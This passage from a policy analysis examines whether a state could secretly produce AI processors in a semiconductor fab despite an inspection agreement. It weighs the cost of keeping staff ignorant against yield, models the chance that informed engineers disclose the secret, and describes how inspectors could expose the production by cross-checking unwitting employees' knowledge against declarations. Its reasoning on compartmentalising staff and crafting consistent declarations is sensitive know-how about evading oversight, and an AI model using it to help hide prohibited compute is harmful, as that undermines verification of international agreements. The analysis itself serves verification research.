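The extra wafers needed for secrecy look affordable for a large country. To make 8 million working Ascend 950 dies over two years, a fab would need about 5,600 wafers a month if the halving time were 6 months and 7,800 if it were 12. The difference is about 4 per cent of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2026. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, the extra wafers would cost about $550 million in total. By comparison, Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024.

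Spare capacity may be harder to find than money. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the quarter whose results it announced in August 2026. That figure covers the whole company, not just its advanced fabs, but it suggests that extra covert wafers would displace orders from paying customers, who would notice longer waits.

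A shortage of memory could make the lost dies matter much less. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make only about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. A producer with enough memory for 300,000 chips could pay for enough wafers to make 400,000 processor dies, lose a quarter of them to secrecy, and still finish 300,000 chips. The lost dies would reduce output if the producer used slower, more plentiful memory, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028.

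A government that treated the chips as a matter of national survival would probably accept the lost yield and output. Patel and colleagues remark that the older lithography machines China can still buy could probably make chips more advanced than 7 nm if someone ignored or subsidised the poor throughput and yield. A state that subsidises inefficient production to get around export controls could also subsidise it to keep a secret.

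### Delay, staff and faulty chips

Delay may hurt more than the wasted silicon. In the model, the fab with a halving time of 12 months needs about 30 months to make as many working dies as the faster fab makes in 24. Appleyard and colleagues compared the costs of delay and poor yield for eight processes that made the same kind of memory chip. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the best producer, when the average chip cost $15 before yield losses. But late entry generally cost companies more than poor starting yields did, because memory prices fell quickly. A covert producer doesn't sell its chips, so falling prices wouldn't hurt it directly. It would care about how much computing power its rivals added during the six-month delay.

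Secrecy also ties up skilled engineers. A fab runs 168 hours a week, so keeping one trusted diagnosis engineer always on duty takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Six such jobs would need about 30 people, all of whom would know what the fab was making. The state could employ fewer and let problems wait until morning, but learning would slow. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process disrupts learning on a fab's existing processes because it draws away scarce engineers. A covert product would probably disrupt learning on the lawful chips made beside it in the same way.

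Dismissing engineers who ask too many questions would also be expensive. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, found that investment in skills specific to one chip company had a significant effect on how well the company learned. Managers at Oak Ridge could replace a curious calutron operator by training another high-school graduate, but a yield engineer who had spent three years learning how one fab's machines behave would be much harder to replace. She would also still have her suspicions after she left.

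Faults that nobody detects in the fab could do the most damage. Suppose the test engineers don't know how the processor will be used and set some limits wrongly, so that 2 per cent of the dies they pass will fail in service. With two dies in each package, about 4 per cent of the finished chips are faulty. A server with eight chips then has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, would contain about 15 on average. The operators would have to find them, and each faulty chip would have wasted a good die and some scarce memory. A state willing to inform only a few people in the plant should therefore probably start with the test engineers, even though they do less than the process engineers to raise yield.

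### How many people to tell

The state has to weigh better yields against the risk that an informed engineer talks. Suppose again that each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it, independently of the others, and that the halving time is 12 months with 20 informed people and 9 months with 40. If the state would lose all its chips after a disclosure, it can compare the two choices by multiplying the average yield under each by the chance that nobody talks.

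| Chance that each person talks | Informed people | Chance that nobody talks | Average yield | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 82% | 30% | 24% |
| 1% | 40 | 67% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 82% | 35% | 28% |

The state does slightly better by leaving the extra 20 engineers ignorant if each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of talking, and slightly better by telling them if that chance is 0.5 per cent. The two choices are equal at about 0.7 per cent. If the state could keep and use the chips made before anyone talked, it would lose less from disclosure and have more reason to tell the engineers.

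## What staff who do not know could still reveal

An engineer who does not know that her plant is breaking an agreement will never report it, but she can still answer questions. If her fab makes 4,000 wafers a month and the state has declared 3,000, an inspector who has read the declaration can discover the discrepancy just by asking her how many the fab makes. Keeping her ignorant therefore protects the secret much better against whistleblowing than against questions from an informed inspector.

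An engineer who believes the cover story may even help the inspector, because she has no reason to lie and would not know which number to change. An accomplice would know which answers are dangerous and could prepare a lie. The state could tell the engineer to give a false figure of 3,000, but she would then have good reason to suspect a breach, and the state would have one more person to keep silent.

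### Checking staff knowledge against a declaration

Baker and colleagues propose interviewing staff because an employee who is unaware of a violation may still know something inconsistent with what the state has declared. Inspectors could show her the declarations about her work and ask whether they are right, or ask her for information that should match them. Seeing the declarations may lead her to discover the violation, whereas she could answer questions without ever learning of it.

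A state would worry about exposing its trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to limit what each side sees. The state loads its declarations onto a personal computer. An employee reads the parts relevant to her job while a representative of the state and a representative of the inspectors watch her from where neither can see the screen or keyboard, so the state can't tell how she answers. The state regularly sends staff to a building the inspectors control, and every visit lasts equally long so that nobody stands out by staying longer.

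The state might send actors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could test whether each person has the knowledge the job requires, and an actor would find it hard to pass as a process integration engineer. They could also check public records and consider whether the number of staff is normal for such a plant.

Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about AI data centres, but inspectors could use the same method in a fab. They could ask about line widths, die sizes, wafers per month and yield, which some staff have to know accurately.

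Other ways of questioning staff would work less well on people who believe a false story. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that organisations could submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no prohibited research is under way. Unwitting staff would sign a similar statement about chip production in good faith. They would also pass even a reliable lie detector test, because they would not be lying.

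Baker and colleagues concede that a state might achieve enough compartmentalization and loyalty for all the accomplices to lie. Loyalty would help only with the accomplices, so compartmentalization would have to keep everyone else from learning facts that contradict the lie, including people who need those facts for their work. The state's best hope would be to write a declaration that appears consistent with what each person knows.

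### Three harmless facts

Suppose a state declares that one of its plants sells only 28 nm chips. It also says that engineers there are developing a 7 nm-class process and that they scrap their test wafers after measuring them, except for a few samples. In fact the plant makes 5,200 wafers a month of a secret AI processor code-named K4. Inspectors interview three people.

| Employee | What the employee knows about K4 | Why it seems to fit the declaration |
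|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Its finest lines are 32 nanometres apart | It could be part of the development work |
| Planner | The plant starts 5,200 wafers of it a month | It could be a 28 nm chip for cars |
| Packaging engineer | Each package holds two dies of 4.0 square centimetres | It could be a large 28 nm chip for network equipment |

None of the three has anything to report, and the inspectors could find an innocent explanation for any two of their answers. The process engineer and the planner might be describing an unusually large development programme. The process engineer and the packaging engineer might both have worked on samples. The planner and the packaging engineer might be describing a successful 28 nm product.

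Together, the three answers describe a large 7 nm-class chip that the plant makes on thousands of wafers and then packages. The state's last excuse would be that nearly all of these wafers are scrap. The inspectors could test this by asking how many K4 packages leave the assembly line. At a yield of 45 per cent, there would be about 167,000 a month, far too many to be samples.

If the state had not declared the development work, the process engineer's answer would have been enough, because a 28 nm chip has no lines that close together. The state could also use a different code name in each department. Inspectors would then have to match the answers by die size, dates and quantities, which is harder in a plant with dozens of products.

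The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mosaic or compilation response*, which applies to requests for US Navy records, defines the idea that apparently harmless pieces of information could reveal a damaging picture when combined. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers this uncontroversial as a fact about information, but notes that people usually raise it as an argument in legal disputes over national security. A government that uses the theory to withhold records could hardly reject it when inspectors rely on it.

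### The chance that somebody works it out

Staff might also put the facts together themselves. If each of n people has a chance p of working out the purpose, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one person does not work out the covert purpose, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that nobody does. Even if p is small, the chance that someone works it out can be high in a large plant.

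| Chance that each person works it out | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p for a covert fab. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) builds a model around the same expression, but uses p for the chance that a person exposes a secret in a given year. Grimes estimated values between about 4 and 245 in a million from three scandals that insiders had exposed. For 1,000 people over five years, his model gives a 2 per cent chance of exposure with the lowest value and 66 per cent with the highest.

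The lowest value comes from the surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed. Grimes divided the risk among all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although he says that far fewer probably knew about the programme. He did this to make his estimate favourable to conspirators. But it counts staff who didn't know about the programme as having kept it secret, so the figure can't show how discreet informed staff are.

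The formula can also mislead because colleagues' suspicions are not independent. If 1,000 people work in 20 groups of 50 whose members share every suspicion, either everyone in a group works out the purpose or no one does. With p at 0.1 per cent, the chance that anyone works it out is then only 2 per cent, instead of 63 per cent, but if it happens, 50 people learn the secret at once. Conversation can also increase p, since a process engineer and a packaging engineer who compare notes at lunch can each learn the significance of what the other has noticed. A newspaper article about covert fabs could make everyone in the plant more suspicious at the same time.

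Some staff are more likely to work out the purpose than others. Suppose that 970 operators, technicians and other staff with little access each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working it out, and that 30 engineers in layout, test and packaging each have a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 works it out is about 96 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the engineers, because the other 970 have only about a 1 per cent chance between them. Replacing every operator with a robot would therefore hardly reduce the risk, but cutting the number of engineers from 30 to ten would reduce it to about 65 per cent.

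### What whistleblowers knew

A person who works out the purpose may still say nothing. If q is the chance that such a person reports it, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With 1,000 people, a p of 0.1 per cent and a q of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report is about 10 per cent. At Crypto AG, Caflisch and Spoerndli suspected for years that something was wrong with the machines but kept working.

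In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47 per cent stood to lose social standing. More than half did suffer retaliation. All of them reported anyway, but most were sure of what they had found. An engineer with only a hunch about a code-named chip would have less reason to take the same risks.

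At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90 per cent had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge, meaning that they understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. At least a third were executives, and between 20 and 33 per cent had been complicit. Beri and Baker don't tally how the whistleblowers found out, but they suggest that only insiders can know about many kinds of wrongdoing, and that executives appear so often because they have the most access. If so, most of these whistleblowers learned about the wrongdoing through their jobs rather than by piecing together clues. In a covert fab, the people most like them would be the managers and the few engineers whom the state had told.

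Two people in the sample were certainly outsiders: Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and the campaigner Erin Brockovich. The sample also suggests that secretive employers can't rely on compartmentalization alone, since intelligence was the most common industry, with 20 per cent of the cases, and the NSA appears three times.

These findings support keeping staff ignorant as a way to prevent whistleblowing, since hardly anyone in the sample reported wrongdoing without understanding it. But Beri and Baker included only successful whistleblowers, so the sample can't show how many employees kept their suspicions to themselves. It also leaves out people who gave investigators a useful fact without realising it, because they wouldn't be on a list of notable whistleblowers.

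### When staff believe the story

The lawful-production cover story is the hardest for either method to defeat. Staff who fully believe the state has declared their AI chips would see nothing to report, so a reward or an anonymous telephone line would not bring them forward. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive, which an engineer who thinks her work is legal does not have.

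Interviews could still expose the breach, but only if inspectors question the right people. Suppose a plant has 1,000 employees and only three planners know the total number of wafers. If the inspectors choose 50 people at random, they have about a 14 per cent chance of including a planner. If they choose by job, they need only one interview, with a planner, or with a test engineer if the state has understated its yield.

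If the state had declared only a national total and spread the extra wafers over several plants, inspectors would have to add up the figures from every plant. The state could also prepare its staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets the state work out which employees it needs to brief.

A government could also refuse inspectors access to staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, as Scher points out, yet Syria's government obstructed them for years. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but in 2022 the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, and that efforts to settle the open questions had failed (UN News, 2022). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons,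 which carries out the inspections, did get some access. OPCW (2024) reports that its team interviewed three people with possible links to the weapons programme in May 2024, during its twenty-seventh round of consultations.

Inspectors learned much more after the government fell that December. By October 2025 they had visited four undeclared locations that they had identified through interviews and other sources (OPCW, 2025). Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that they later found dozens of undeclared munitions and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW does not say which information came from interviews, and at least some of the people it questioned probably knew they had worked on weapons. The case is therefore better evidence that a state can keep inspectors away from its staff than that unwitting staff would reveal a covert program.

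Baker and colleagues note that if a state refuses to cooperate, such as by denying access, inspectors could presume that it is breaking the agreement, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. But inspectors wouldn't learn from a refusal how many chips the state had made or where they were.

At an undeclared fab, inspectors would have no staff list and no declaration to check interview answers against, so they would have to start with people outside the plant. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing equipment vendors and the technicians who install heating and air conditioning to find undeclared data centres, and a fab depends on similar outside suppliers. A technician who serviced the air filters in a building registered as a furniture warehouse could tell an inspector that it had a clean room without knowing anything about chips.
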